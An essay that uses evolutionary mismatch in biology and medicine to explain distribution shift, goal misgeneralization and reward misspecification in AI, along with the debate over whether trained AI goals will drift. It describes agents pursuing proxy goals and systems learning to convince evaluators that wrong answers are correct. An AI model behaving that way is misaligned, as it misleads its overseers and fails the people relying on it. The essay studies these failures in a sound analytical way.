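# Treating AI failures as mismatch: when to change the environment and when to repair the objective

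## What counts as a mismatch, and what counts as a remedy?

In evolutionary biology, a mismatch is a trait that harms an organism because its surroundings differ from those in which the trait evolved. A close counterpart in machine learning is a system that performs well in training but worse in use, because it meets different situations there. Biologists and doctors often treat a mismatch by changing the surroundings rather than the organism. AI developers can change either the system's surroundings or the system itself, and it is not always obvious which will work.

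The usual illustration of mismatch is the sea turtle. A loggerhead hatchling finds the water by crawling towards short-wavelength light and away from tall dark shapes such as dunes. ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and What To Do About It* (2024) explains that this rule led hatchlings to the sea for many generations because the water reliably reflects more light than the land behind the beach. Then people put up houses and street lights, and the same rule began to send hatchlings inland.

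McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, measured how often hatchlings lost their way on one stretch of Florida's Gulf coast. Between 2018 and 2023, hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests there, and at 377 of them (36%) at least five hatchlings left tracks that strayed from the way to the sea. The statewide figure for 2018 was 3%. About 39% of the hatchlings that strayed reached the water anyway, and biologists generally presume that the rest died.

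One could darken the beach or change the turtle. Florida has chosen to darken the beach, and none of the sources cited here describes an attempt to breed turtles that ignore street lights. The state's wildlife commission recommends shielded, downward-facing lamps that emit only long wavelengths, and rebuilt dunes can hide the town behind a dark silhouette. In Sarasota County, according to *Switch On the Night*, an article on lighting policy, mandatory lighting codes worked better than cages or artificial hatcheries. However, McNally and colleagues report that few property owners adopt the recommended lamps and that even amber LEDs can lead hatchlings astray.

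For some animals, a mismatch can be remedied by changing either the environment or the animal. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes island birds that evolved without mammalian predators and have no fear of them. When people introduce such predators, the birds often cannot learn to be afraid. Conservationists can then remove the predators or breed more fearful birds.

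### A general form

Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, give a schema that covers all of these cases. Take a phenotype P (an organism's observable traits), its actual environment E_m, a reference environment E_r, and a measure f of how well the organism does. P is in a state of mismatch if it does worse by f in E_m than it would in E_r:

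f(P, E_m) < f(P, E_r)

The formula compares two environments and holds the organism fixed. It does not imply that anything is wrong with P or specify which side to change.

The reference environment depends on the timescale. On the evolutionary timescale, biologists call it the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. Griffiths and Bourrat treat this as a set of parameters in a model of natural selection, a weighted sum of the environments that a population lived through while the trait evolved, rather than a particular savannah at a particular date, as the phrase suggests. On the developmental timescale, the organism adjusts itself during its own life, and the adjustment may turn out wrong. Their example is a water flea that grows defensive armour when it detects chemical traces of predators. If it then ends up in a pool with no predators, it has used resources on armour that it could have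 used to produce offspring.

The flea's error can have two causes. The world may have changed so that the chemical no longer predicts predators, in which case most fleas will make the same error. Or the world may be the one in which fleas evolved, "normal but noisy", and this flea was unlucky. Even an optimal rule produces some mismatched individuals at a predictable rate if it relies on imperfect cues. The two cases call for different versions of f. Detecting a change in the world requires comparing expected fitness, the average over all the pools a flea might land in, while describing the unlucky flea requires realized fitness, the number of offspring it had.

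Each term in the schema has a counterpart in AI. The phenotype becomes the trained system, and fitness becomes the designers' measure of success. The actual environment becomes the deployment distribution, the range and frequency of situations that the system meets in use. The reference environment becomes the training distribution, the range and frequency of those it met in training. This last match is unusually close, because a weighted sum of past environments is already close to a distribution in the statistical sense. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector that learned from pictures of cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on sand.

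Any difference between the training and deployment distributions is a distribution shift. A shift is a mismatch only if performance falls, and only the drop counts as mismatch. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time on new records from West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. The mismatch is the nine-point drop. A perfect remedy for it would still leave the model wrong about 30% of people, which is its error rate without any shift.

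### Someone has to choose the measure

Biologists can usually use fitness as the measure, though even they disagree. Lloyd and colleagues allow welfare as an alternative, because a disease of old age may barely affect reproduction and still be worth curing. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, counts a trait as mismatched if it can no longer produce the effect for which natural selection favoured it, whether or not this causes harm. On that definition, mice in a place without cats are mismatched because they have no cats to escape, even though they are better off. Most people would want a definition under which the mice have no problem, and the schema gives one as long as f measures how the mice fare.

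AI developers have no default of this kind. They must write f down, and a plausible choice can hide the failure that matters. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe two driving models that learned to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads a little better than model B but responds worse to rare hazards. These hazards are so rare that they hardly affect the average imitation score, so A scores higher even though it is catastrophically worse at driving safely. If A is then used in a district with somewhat more hazards, a developer who tracks the imitation score may see almost no decline and conclude that there is no mismatch, but would find a serious one by counting collisions.

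They propose replacing the single score with many separate requirements, each with its own loss function, distribution of situations and acceptable threshold. Once a car meets the imitation requirement, further gains on wide roads cannot make up for a failure at hazards. Someone still has to choose f by picking the requirements and thresholds, but this approach makes that choice visible.

### When the inputs change, and when the right answer changes

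Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what changes between training and use. If X is the input and Y is the right answer, a covariate shift changes the mix of inputs, P(X), but not the right answer for any given input, P(Y|X). A concept shift changes P(Y|X), so the same input now has a different right answer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" more broadly, to include the arrival of a new category, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs.

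The employment task shows both. For the covariate case, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, as if someone had collected the data near a college campus. It reached 66% accuracy on the general population, while a new model trained on people of all ages reached 73%. In a milder version, where the training data contained too many young people, the researchers gave the older people more weight and raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without needing new records.

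The example of concept shift compares West Virginia and Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the records. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so two people with identical records had different chances of holding a job depending on their state. Reweighting the records does not add the missing information. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

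The contrast seems to hold fairly widely. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that reweighting and related methods can often deal with part of a covariate shift because something in the data-generating process has stayed stable, and that a concept shift removes this stability. Concept shift is also common. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which it was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real cases.

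Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the system can perceive. If the hatchling senses only that it is brighter to the left, the street light has caused a concept shift, because the brighter side used to be where the sea was and is now where the road is. If the animal could tell a lamp from a moonlit horizon, the lamp would just be a new kind of input. Adding education to the census records had a similar effect on the employment model. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that if an input never occurred in training, the training data do not determine a right answer for it, so there is no earlier answer to compare with the one in use. The standard definition of concept shift therefore does not work for wholly new inputs, which are often the ones people worry about most. Chen and Xia address this by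 comparing each new input with nearby ones from training.

### The training objective and the learned goal

So far a failure has meant a wrong answer. For systems that act over many steps, we also need to distinguish the training objective from the learned goal. The training objective is the reward or loss that designers use to train the system. The learned goal is what the trained system's behaviour pursues, whether or not the system represents a goal internally. Evolution again offers a parallel. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) notes that natural selection optimised for descendants, but humans care more about food and love.

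*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows why the distinction is useful. An agent moved through a simulated landscape and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then changed the agent's situation in two ways.

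- They turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent.
- They replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered round the obstacles as deftly as before and followed its new partner from one wrong sphere to the next. Its reward kept falling, and the agent could observe this.

Both are mismatches, by the same measure and in the same agent. With the inverted view it lost its competence. With the anti-expert it kept its competence and pursued the wrong goal, which was to follow the partner. That was also the costlier failure, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores around zero, and this one went well below. Following the partner is a proxy goal: it calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations and for different behaviour elsewhere.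 When a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there, researchers speak of goal misgeneralization. (The flea is in a similar position if the chemical it relies on no longer signals predators.)

The reward in this experiment was correct because it depended only on getting the order right, never on following anyone. Reward misspecification is a separate fault, in which the training objective scores unwanted behaviour highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. A system with that fault can misbehave even in the situations it trained on, where there is no mismatch.

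An agent that behaves unexpectedly in new surroundings may be pursuing a learned goal rather than acting erratically. Brown and Young (2026) tested something close to this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, most of them on one object and then on another. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, a choice it had never faced in training. If the agents were merely erratic, no ranking of the objects would predict their choices, but a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second. These are small agents in toy mazes, but their behaviour in new surroundings had a structure that the training objective did not determine.

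### Four places to intervene

A developer who faces a mismatch can act at four points. The agent with the misleading partner serves to illustrate them.

| Where to intervene | What the developer changes | For the sphere-visiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | The situations the system meets once it is in use | Pair it only with partners that know the correct order |
| A check on inputs | Whether the system acts alone on an unfamiliar input | Stop it, or call a person, when a partner behaves unlike those in training |
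| Training situations | The range and frequency of situations in training | Include some partners that go the wrong way |
| The objective | The reward or loss, or the learned goal directly | Alter the reward, or remove the tendency to follow |

A lighting ordinance belongs in the top row. ProSocial World also suggests having volunteers carry hatchlings to the sea, which is roughly equivalent to an input check that hands control to a person. The entry for the objective seems odd for this agent because its reward was already right, so any repair there would have to go beyond correcting an error in the reward.

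Limits on use, input checks and new training situations leave the training objective unchanged, so they count as environment-side remedies. Changing the objective, or changing the learned goal directly, is an objective-side remedy.

Broader training has features of both remedies. The developer changes only the training situations and leaves the reward alone, but the resulting system can have a different learned goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise reduces the problem by adapting only the training environments. The biological comparison is weakest here. Exposing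 turtles to more street lights would change the species, if at all, over many generations in which a great many hatchlings would die, whereas a developer can rerun training with different levels. So "change the environment" can mean either keeping an AI system away from situations it handles badly or putting those situations into its training so that it becomes a different system.

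## How does medicine treat mismatch?

Scurvy is a mismatch that is easy to cure by changing the environment. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but the shared ancestors of monkeys and apes lost the ability, presumably because they ate plenty of fruit. Morris (2019) explains in *Be fruitful and multiply* that the loss becomes dangerous when people go without fruit and vegetables, as on a long sea voyage. Access to fresh food solves the problem, so there has been no need to restore the ability.

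Other old conditions are harder to restore. In their review *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish reducing a mismatch from buffering its effects. Reducing it means bringing the surroundings closer to those in which the trait evolved, while buffering means leaving the surroundings as they are and limiting the harm they do. For example, the planners of a new town can space out its buildings. Tokyo won't be rebuilt that way, but parks and quieter streets might at least make people there feel less crowded. Yong, Lim and colleagues recommend reducing mismatch wherever feasible, but expect that often it won't be.

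Yong and colleagues focus mainly on social stress, and most of their remedies are proposals. Randomised trials for several physical diseases let us check whether medicine treats mismatch by changing the environment, and how well that works.

### Short sight: daylight or eye drops

A short-sighted eye has usually grown too long, so distant objects come into focus in front of the retina. The condition has spread quickly. In the United States, its prevalence rose from 25% to 42% in a generation, according to *Low concentration atropine eye drops and progression of myopia in children* (Azuara-Blanco, Logan and colleagues, 2026). Genes don't change fast enough to explain this rise, and the main suspected causes are close work and time indoors. Time indoors may matter because bright outdoor light releases dopamine in the retina, which restrains the growth of the eye.

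Schoolwork is harder to change than time outdoors. *Preventing myopia in East Asia* (Ha and He, 2019) says East Asian societies are unlikely to care less about academic performance, and looks for other risk factors that can be modified, including time outdoors.

*Effect of time spent outdoors at school on the development of myopia* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of extra outdoor time in 12 primary schools in Guangzhou. Six schools gave first-grade children an extra 40 minutes outdoors each school day. After three years, 30.4% of those children had become short-sighted, against 39.5% in the other six schools. *Risk Factors for Incident Myopia among Teenaged Students of the Experimental Class* quotes these figures alongside a larger effect from southern Taiwan, where 8.41% of children became short-sighted in a year, against 17.65% in a control group. The Taiwanese school locked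 pupils out of their classrooms during breaks, which gave them up to 80 extra minutes outdoors a day. Morgan (2015), in *Abstracts from the 15th International Myopia Conference*, suggests that the effect was larger in Taiwan because the children got more extra time outdoors.

Later work suggests the effect is real but smaller. A Cochrane review, *Interventions to increase time spent outdoors for preventing incidence and progression* (2024), pooled five randomised trials with 10,733 children. At two years, 22.5% of the children in the outdoor groups were short-sighted, compared with 26.7% of the controls. The difference was larger at three years (30.5% against 39.8%), but it came from one trial and the confidence interval just included no effect. The reviewers were less sure that time outdoors slows short sight once it has begun.

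The newest meta-analysis, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative effectiveness of outdoor and exercise interventions for myopia control in children*, covers 16 trials. More time outdoors slowed the growth of the eye by 0.08 mm, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.13 mm. The effect on the strength of lens a child needs was 0.07 dioptres, too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. (Opticians usually prescribe in steps of 0.25.)

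Atropine eye drops instead act on the eye itself. *Navigating the Core Challenges of Atropine Therapy in Myopia* describes a trial of 400 children, published in 2006, in which myopia worsened by 0.28 dioptres over two years with a 1% solution, compared with 1.20 with placebo. The drops also blurred near vision and made the children sensitive to light, and after the children stopped using them, their myopia worsened by about 1.2 dioptres, according to *Atropine Eye Drops in Childhood Myopia Control*.

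Doctors now favour much weaker drops. Azuara-Blanco and colleagues randomly assigned 289 British children to a 0.01% solution or a placebo. After two years, the treated children's short-sightedness had progressed by 0.33 dioptres less and their eyes had grown by 0.14 mm less, with no more adverse events than in the placebo group. In the Cochrane review, the outdoor programmes reduced eye growth by only 0.04 mm over the same period. That comparison overstates the drug's advantage, because the British children were already short-sighted, while the outdoor trials mostly took whole classes of six- to nine-year-olds, many of whom had little progression to prevent.

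Prevention allows a fairer comparison between drugs and changes to the environment. *Prophylactic treatment of childhood myopia* reports a meta-analysis of weak atropine drops in 644 children who were close to becoming short-sighted. The drops cut their risk by 38% over one to two years. In the Cochrane review, time outdoors cut the risk by 16% at two years. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, and one of the four atropine studies was not randomised. Still, atropine does at least as well as restoring some of the outdoor time missing from modern childhood, even though the drug doesn't replace anything that is missing.

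Glasses correct a child's vision without changing the eye or the child's surroundings. They are a complete remedy if the measure is how well someone can read a road sign, but they do nothing about the eye's excess length, which raises the risk of retinal detachment and glaucoma in later life.

### Peanut allergy: an input the body needs early

For years doctors in Britain and the United States advised parents of high-risk infants to keep peanuts away from them. Researchers then noticed that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Jewish children in Israel, where babies commonly eat peanut snacks. One explanation is that the immune system comes to tolerate a food if the first exposure is through the gut, but may come to attack it if the first exposure is through broken skin. A baby who never eats peanuts can still be exposed to peanut dust at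 home through skin broken by eczema.

In the LEAP trial, published in 2015, Du Toit and colleagues randomly assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until the age of five. Among infants with no sign of sensitivity at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut became allergic, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it. Among infants who already reacted slightly to a skin test, 35.3% of those who avoided peanut became allergic, compared with 10.6% of those who ate it. In a 2023 meta-analysis of four trials with 3,796 infants, Scarpone and colleagues estimated that eating peanut early reduced the risk of peanut allergy by about 69%.

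The protection also outlasted the treatment. After both groups had avoided peanut for a year, 4.8% of the former eaters were allergic, compared with 18.6% of the original avoiders, and a large gap remained in early adolescence. The trial changed only what the children ate, but their immune systems ended up different, so the treatment is hard to classify as a change to either the environment or the organism. The case most resembles the water flea's developmental mismatch.

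It also did not recreate an ancestral diet. Peanuts come from South America, and most of these children's ancestors could not have seen one until the last few centuries. The infants needed early exposure, by mouth, to a food they would encounter anyway.

### Obesity: a strong cause that is hard to remove

In *The future of evolutionary medicine*, Natterson-Horowitz, Aktipis and colleagues (2023) call obesity the clearest example of a mismatch that matters for public health. Humans evolved a liking for sugar and fat when both were scarce, and the food industry now supplies both in abundance. They want policy to shift from individual diets towards the whole population, through measures such as food taxes and limits on advertising to children, partly because obesity, once established, creates new physiological set points that make the body resist permanent weight loss.

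Changing the food available to people can have a large effect on how much they eat and weigh, at least under tightly controlled conditions. Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live on a research ward for four weeks and eat as much as they liked. For two weeks the meals were ultra-processed, and for two weeks they were minimally processed, with the same calories, sugar, fat and fibre on offer. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the minimally processed diet.

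Governments have less control over the food supply than a ward kitchen does. Britain's levy on sugary soft drinks, which took effect in 2018, is one of the better-studied attempts to change a whole population's diet. Rogers and colleagues (2023) compared obesity among English schoolchildren with the trend expected without the levy. Among girls aged 10 and 11, obesity was 8% lower in relative terms, but there was no clear change among boys of that age or among younger children. The study was observational, so something other than the levy may explain part of the difference.

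Drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite, have had much larger effects on the people who take them. The STEP 1 trial (Wilding et al., 2021) assigned 1,961 adults to weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo, along with advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost 14.9% of their body weight and the placebo group 2.4%. The researchers then stopped the injections and followed some participants for another year. Those who had taken semaglutide regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

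The drug buffers patients against the mismatch but does not change what shops sell, and their appetite returns when the injections stop. A levy has a modest effect, but it reaches every child and may prevent some obesity. The ward experiment suggests that the environmental diagnosis is right, but no government has found a way to change more than a small part of what people eat.

### Gut worms: a good story and a weak treatment

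Intestinal worms infected most humans for most of history, and they survive by releasing molecules that calm the host's immune system. Rich countries have largely got rid of them. Over the past four decades, asthma, eczema and type 1 diabetes have become more common, and Yong and colleagues cite the loss of worms as a cause of chronic inflammatory disease. If so, giving patients worms might help.

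In an early trial with no placebo group, Summers and colleagues (2005) gave pig whipworm eggs to 29 people with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, and 23 of them had improved after 24 weeks. Schölmerich and colleagues (2017) then compared three doses with a placebo in 252 patients. At 12 weeks, 47% of those on the highest dose were in remission, compared with 43% of those on the placebo. Remission rates on the two lower doses were slightly below the placebo rate. Bager and colleagues (2010) had already found no benefit against hay fever in a placebo-controlled trial of 100 people.

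This plausible idea may have failed partly because of timing. The evidence that microbes and parasites protect people comes largely from exposure early in life, but these trials treated adults who were already ill. Adding worms to a mature immune system may be like feeding peanuts to someone who already has the allergy, whereas LEAP reached infants before most of them had become allergic.

The choice of worm may also have mattered. Researchers used a pig parasite because it does not settle permanently in people, which makes it safer but possibly less effective. Alternatively, worms may never have been the important factor. Natterson-Horowitz and colleagues list other changes over the same period that could disturb the immune system, including antibiotics, Caesarean births and formula feeding. Populations that lost their worms usually underwent all of these changes too, so researchers cannot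 separate their effects by comparing past and present.

### A guide to where to look

Morris proposes that researchers use mismatch as a rule of thumb for narrowing the search for treatments, rather than as an explanation. Poor adaptation may be the wrong explanation for a disease that barely affects reproduction, but asking what has changed in people's surroundings can still reveal a cause that doctors can act on.

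Short sight shows that identifying a disease as a mismatch can still leave its cause and remedy uncertain. Besides the theories about daylight and close work, Morris describes one that blames modern diets for raising insulin levels, which might let the eye grow too long. Each of the three theories calls for a different remedy. Outdoor programmes have succeeded, but it is still unclear which part of being outdoors helps. According to *Photobiomodulation Therapy*, measurements from a later Taiwanese trial suggest that shade under trees or light in a hallway may be enough. Weng and colleagues found the largest effect on eye growth for racket sports, which make children keep changing focus, though the trials behind that result were small.

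Morris points out that a heuristic's mistakes are systematic. The likely mistake here is to overlook treatments unrelated to what changed, such as atropine, which no one would find by comparing modern children with hunter-gatherers.

Critics also object, more basically, that nobody knows the ancestral environment well enough to copy it. *The Evolutionary Misfit* (Amatori, 2025) warns that our ancestors lived in many habitats and in many ways, and that it is easy to slip into "paleofantasy", the belief that everyone was healthier then. Researchers infer past patterns of growth and reproduction from fossils and present-day small-scale societies, and Natterson-Horowitz and colleagues concede that both give a flawed picture. *An evolutionary mismatch narrative to improve lifestyle medicine* (Basile, Renner and colleagues, 2021) notes that there was no one ancestral diet for the "paleo" diet to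 copy, although people in trials of the modern version have shown some physiological improvements.

These objections are strong against anyone who recommends a practice because it is ancient, but they weaken the best results above much less. The case for early peanut feeding came from comparing children in two modern countries, and the case for daylight from comparing children who now spend more or less time outside. Neither depended on knowing how people lived in the Pleistocene. The aim is to find the one useful element of the old conditions and supply it without the rest, which included a great deal of infectious disease.

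Evolutionary medicine generally recommends changing environments rather than organisms. Amatori, for instance, thinks that measures for whole populations offer the most leverage. This approach works in some cases but not all. Restoring an old condition works well when the missing thing is known and cheap, as with vitamin C, and moderately well for daylight, but some inputs have to arrive while the body is still developing. Where the surroundings will not change, or the disease has already taken hold, doctors treat the body. For obesity, that has worked far better for individual patients than anything yet done to the food supply.

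### Why medicine leaves the genes alone

None of these treatments changes the inherited trait, and natural selection is too slow to change it on a medical timescale. Amatori gives the example of the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which spread among herding peoples only after they took up dairying. Thousands of years later, it is still unevenly distributed around the world.

Gene editing is faster, but most mismatch diseases have no obvious target for it. Short sight and obesity each involve hundreds of genetic variants with small effects, and many variants affect more than one trait. Amatori describes how the strong inflammatory responses that protect young people from infection can contribute to chronic disease later in life. An edit that prevented the later disease might also remove the protection.

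Sickle-cell disease is a rare case with a clear target, because a single variant causes it. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a therapy in which doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them to make fetal haemoglobin, destroy the remaining marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. The American list price was $2.2 million. Even this treatment leaves the sickle variant in place and does not reach the patient's eggs or sperm.

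Editing an embryo would change the inherited trait, but it also raises a problem of consent. Parents can withdraw a child from an outdoor class or a trial of eye drops if it goes badly, but they cannot withdraw an edit that their grandchildren will inherit, and the grandchildren have no say. The edit might also not suit the grandchildren's surroundings. One copy of the sickle variant gives some protection against malaria, so a family that had removed it would be worse off if its descendants moved somewhere malaria is common.

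## Does a diagnosis of mismatch say which side to fix?

Doctors leave their patients' genes alone mostly for practical reasons. Someone might also argue from the idea of mismatch itself that the surroundings need fixing, because the organism did well until they changed. A similar argument could be made about AI.

1. The system does well in the conditions that shaped it and badly in the conditions it now meets.
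2. The system is the same in both, so the change in conditions caused the failure.
3. The way to fix a failure is to undo whatever caused it.
4. Therefore the developers should change the conditions and leave the system alone.

The first two steps are often true, but the argument wrongly assumes that fixing a failure means undoing its cause. When a British driver gets into trouble by keeping to the left in France, the change of country is the cause, but nobody concludes that France should switch sides.

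### Two ways out of the same mismatch

A mismatch is a relation between a trait and an environment, so changing either can remove it. The fearless island birds described earlier show the possible combinations.

| | Old environment: no predators | New environment: predators |
|---|---|---|
| **Old trait: fearless** | The birds thrive | The birds may die out |
| **Changed trait: fearful** | The birds survive, perhaps with some wasted caution | The birds have a better chance of surviving |

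The table gives no reason to change the environment rather than the trait. Population geneticists use a slightly larger table. *Correction* (2025), a note amending a paper on mismatch and disease, describes three genotypes in two environments, with a fitness for each of the six combinations.

Breeding fearful birds may have a drawback if the predators later disappear. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that fearlessness may have left the birds freer for other activities, although it may also have been a neutral trait. Repairs to AI systems can have similar drawbacks. If developers removed the sphere-visiting agent's tendency to follow its partner, the agent would be safe from bad partners but would lose the benefit of good ones. Ideally, it would follow a partner only while following earned reward.

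The choice therefore depends on what each change would cost, who has the authority to make it and how long it would last. Some water insects lay their eggs on solar panels, which polarise light more strongly than water does. Lloyd and colleagues report that Horváth's team made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive by adding white borders. The choice was easy because the borders are cheap and the panels' owners can add them without anyone else's agreement. But to find this remedy, the researchers had to work out which cue attracted the insects, because knowing only that the insects were mismatched would not have led them to it.

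Sometimes neither side can change. RuBisCO, the enzyme that plants use to capture carbon, evolved before there was much oxygen in the air, and oxygen interferes with it. Plants can't restore the old atmosphere, and the enzyme still has this weakness, so organisms have evolved ways to keep oxygen away from it or limit the damage.

The literature on mismatch is more helpful on diagnosis than on treatment, and even a precise diagnosis leaves the choice of remedy open. Bourrat and Griffiths argue in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine* that researchers who model mismatch have a rigorous theory that distinguishes several forms of it. But a reviewer whose comments ProSocial World published complained that the tutorial by Lloyd and colleagues barely covered "what to do about it", despite its original title, and asked for a new title. The published title mentions only how to evaluate a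 mismatch.

The same diagnosis can even be a reason to consider changing the organism. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, as quoted in *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if a proposed change to the human body would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved that way. One acceptable answer is a mismatch, in which the environment has changed and a compromise that once suited people no longer does. *Evolution heuristic*, a summary of their approach, gives two others: evolution's standard differs from ours, and technology can make changes that natural selection could not.

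### Patients and models

The practical reasons doctors avoid editing genes mostly do not apply to AI. Developers can retrain a model, and *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* notes that trained networks are very cheap to copy. A developer can therefore alter one copy, compare it with the original and discard the copy if it is worse, which parents who edit an embryo cannot do.

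Developers may also know a model's reference environment much better than biologists know an organism's. If they have kept the training data, they can look up what the model encountered in training and test it again under those conditions. A hospital that buys a model from another company usually has neither the data nor the right to retrain, so it may have to change how it uses the model even if retraining would work better.

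A further difference concerns whose aims count. A patient's own aims set the standard for success: a doctor who persuaded a short-sighted patient to stop caring about distant objects would not have treated the short sight. A model's learned goal has no such authority. If it differs from what the designers intended, they may replace it, and the model's success at pursuing it is no defence. (Anyone who thinks that some AI systems have interests of their own will want to qualify this.)

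All this makes it easier to try to repair the system, but does not guarantee that the repair will work. According to *Distribution shifts and the importance of AI safety*, developers can usually recover by trial and error from failures that a shift reveals, but they have no principled way to find every such failure in advance. Trial and error is a worse plan when systems are powerful enough for a single error to do lasting damage.

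### Contraception and the choice of measure

Contraception is a failure if the measure is reproductive fitness, because people act on a desire for sex that used to lead to children, in an environment where it often doesn't. It is a success for the people who use it, since they wanted to avoid a pregnancy and did. One could remove the mismatch by banning contraceptives or by making people want as many children as possible, but hardly anyone would call either a cure.

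Morris gives a starker example of how fitness differs from health. A childless woman of 30, an only child of only children, has had her tubes tied. Her chance of passing on her genes will stay close to zero, but her health can still improve or decline over the following decades.

Contraceptives have even been proposed as a remedy for mismatch. Women in foraging societies have more pregnancies and breastfeed for longer, so they have fewer menstrual cycles, which may partly explain why they get less breast cancer. Morris describes a suggestion that certain contraceptive pills could imitate some of this older hormonal pattern, though another researcher argues that the evidence does not support it. Whether the pill is evidence of a mismatch or a possible treatment for one therefore depends on whether we measure number of descendants or health.

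Unlike natural selection, which intended nothing for people, AI designers intend their systems to do particular things, and they bear the consequences when the systems don't. When the coin-collecting agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, it achieved the goal it had learned, but that was no use to anyone who wanted the coin.

### Does human evolution show that AI goals will drift?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, and Nate Soares draw a much larger lesson from contraception. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, directly or by helping relatives, but humans do not set out to maximise it. Both writers argue by analogy that training an AI hard on some objective need not produce an AI that pursues that objective. Yudkowsky adds that human behaviour diverged from genetic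 fitness late and quickly, as humans acquired a great deal of new technology. If AI followed the same pattern, a system could behave well until it became much more capable and only then go wrong.

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, disputes the first premise. Suppose a breeder wants pale moths and starts with 100 moths, among which the gene variant for paleness has a frequency of 0.6. All 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm), the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The pale variant's frequency rises to 0.675. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the two fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was.

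The mathematics is the same when birds do the selecting. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this part of the argument by finding that each of four definitions of fitness can measure the intensity of selection. Sotala adds that what natural selection favours keeps changing. Soot in English cities made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to pale ones. AI developers can keep their criterion constant, so Sotala thinks the analogy, if it shows anything, is weak evidence that trained goals will last.

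Sotala also denies that contraception marks a sharp break with the past. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraceptives, often by infanticide, which followed 54 of 141 births in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia. People have always wanted children alongside other things, and most still do. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them.

A critic replying to Sotala accepts most of the biology but not the conclusion. The breeder chooses a colour and then arranges for it to have higher fitness. In the wild, the surroundings determine which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and that colour spreads, so reproduction is closer to a target than any particular colour is. A changing criterion also doesn't separate evolution from all machine learning. A Go-playing system that trains against copies of itself may earn reward for a tactic early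 on and lose with it once its opponents have learned to respond. Most importantly, the argument does not require new desires, because old desires can persist while their consequences change, as the falling number of children shows.

In response, Sotala accepts that a goal, once formed, can have different effects in new conditions whatever the training process was meant to achieve, so designers have no particular reason to expect the intended behaviour there. But Sotala rejects the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect AI behaviour to depart from its objective almost beyond recognition, because human motives remain recognisable.

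Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, goes further and counts humans as a success for evolution. Cannell estimates that humans have more than 10,000 times as many gene copies as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, one might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out, but nobody has found any.

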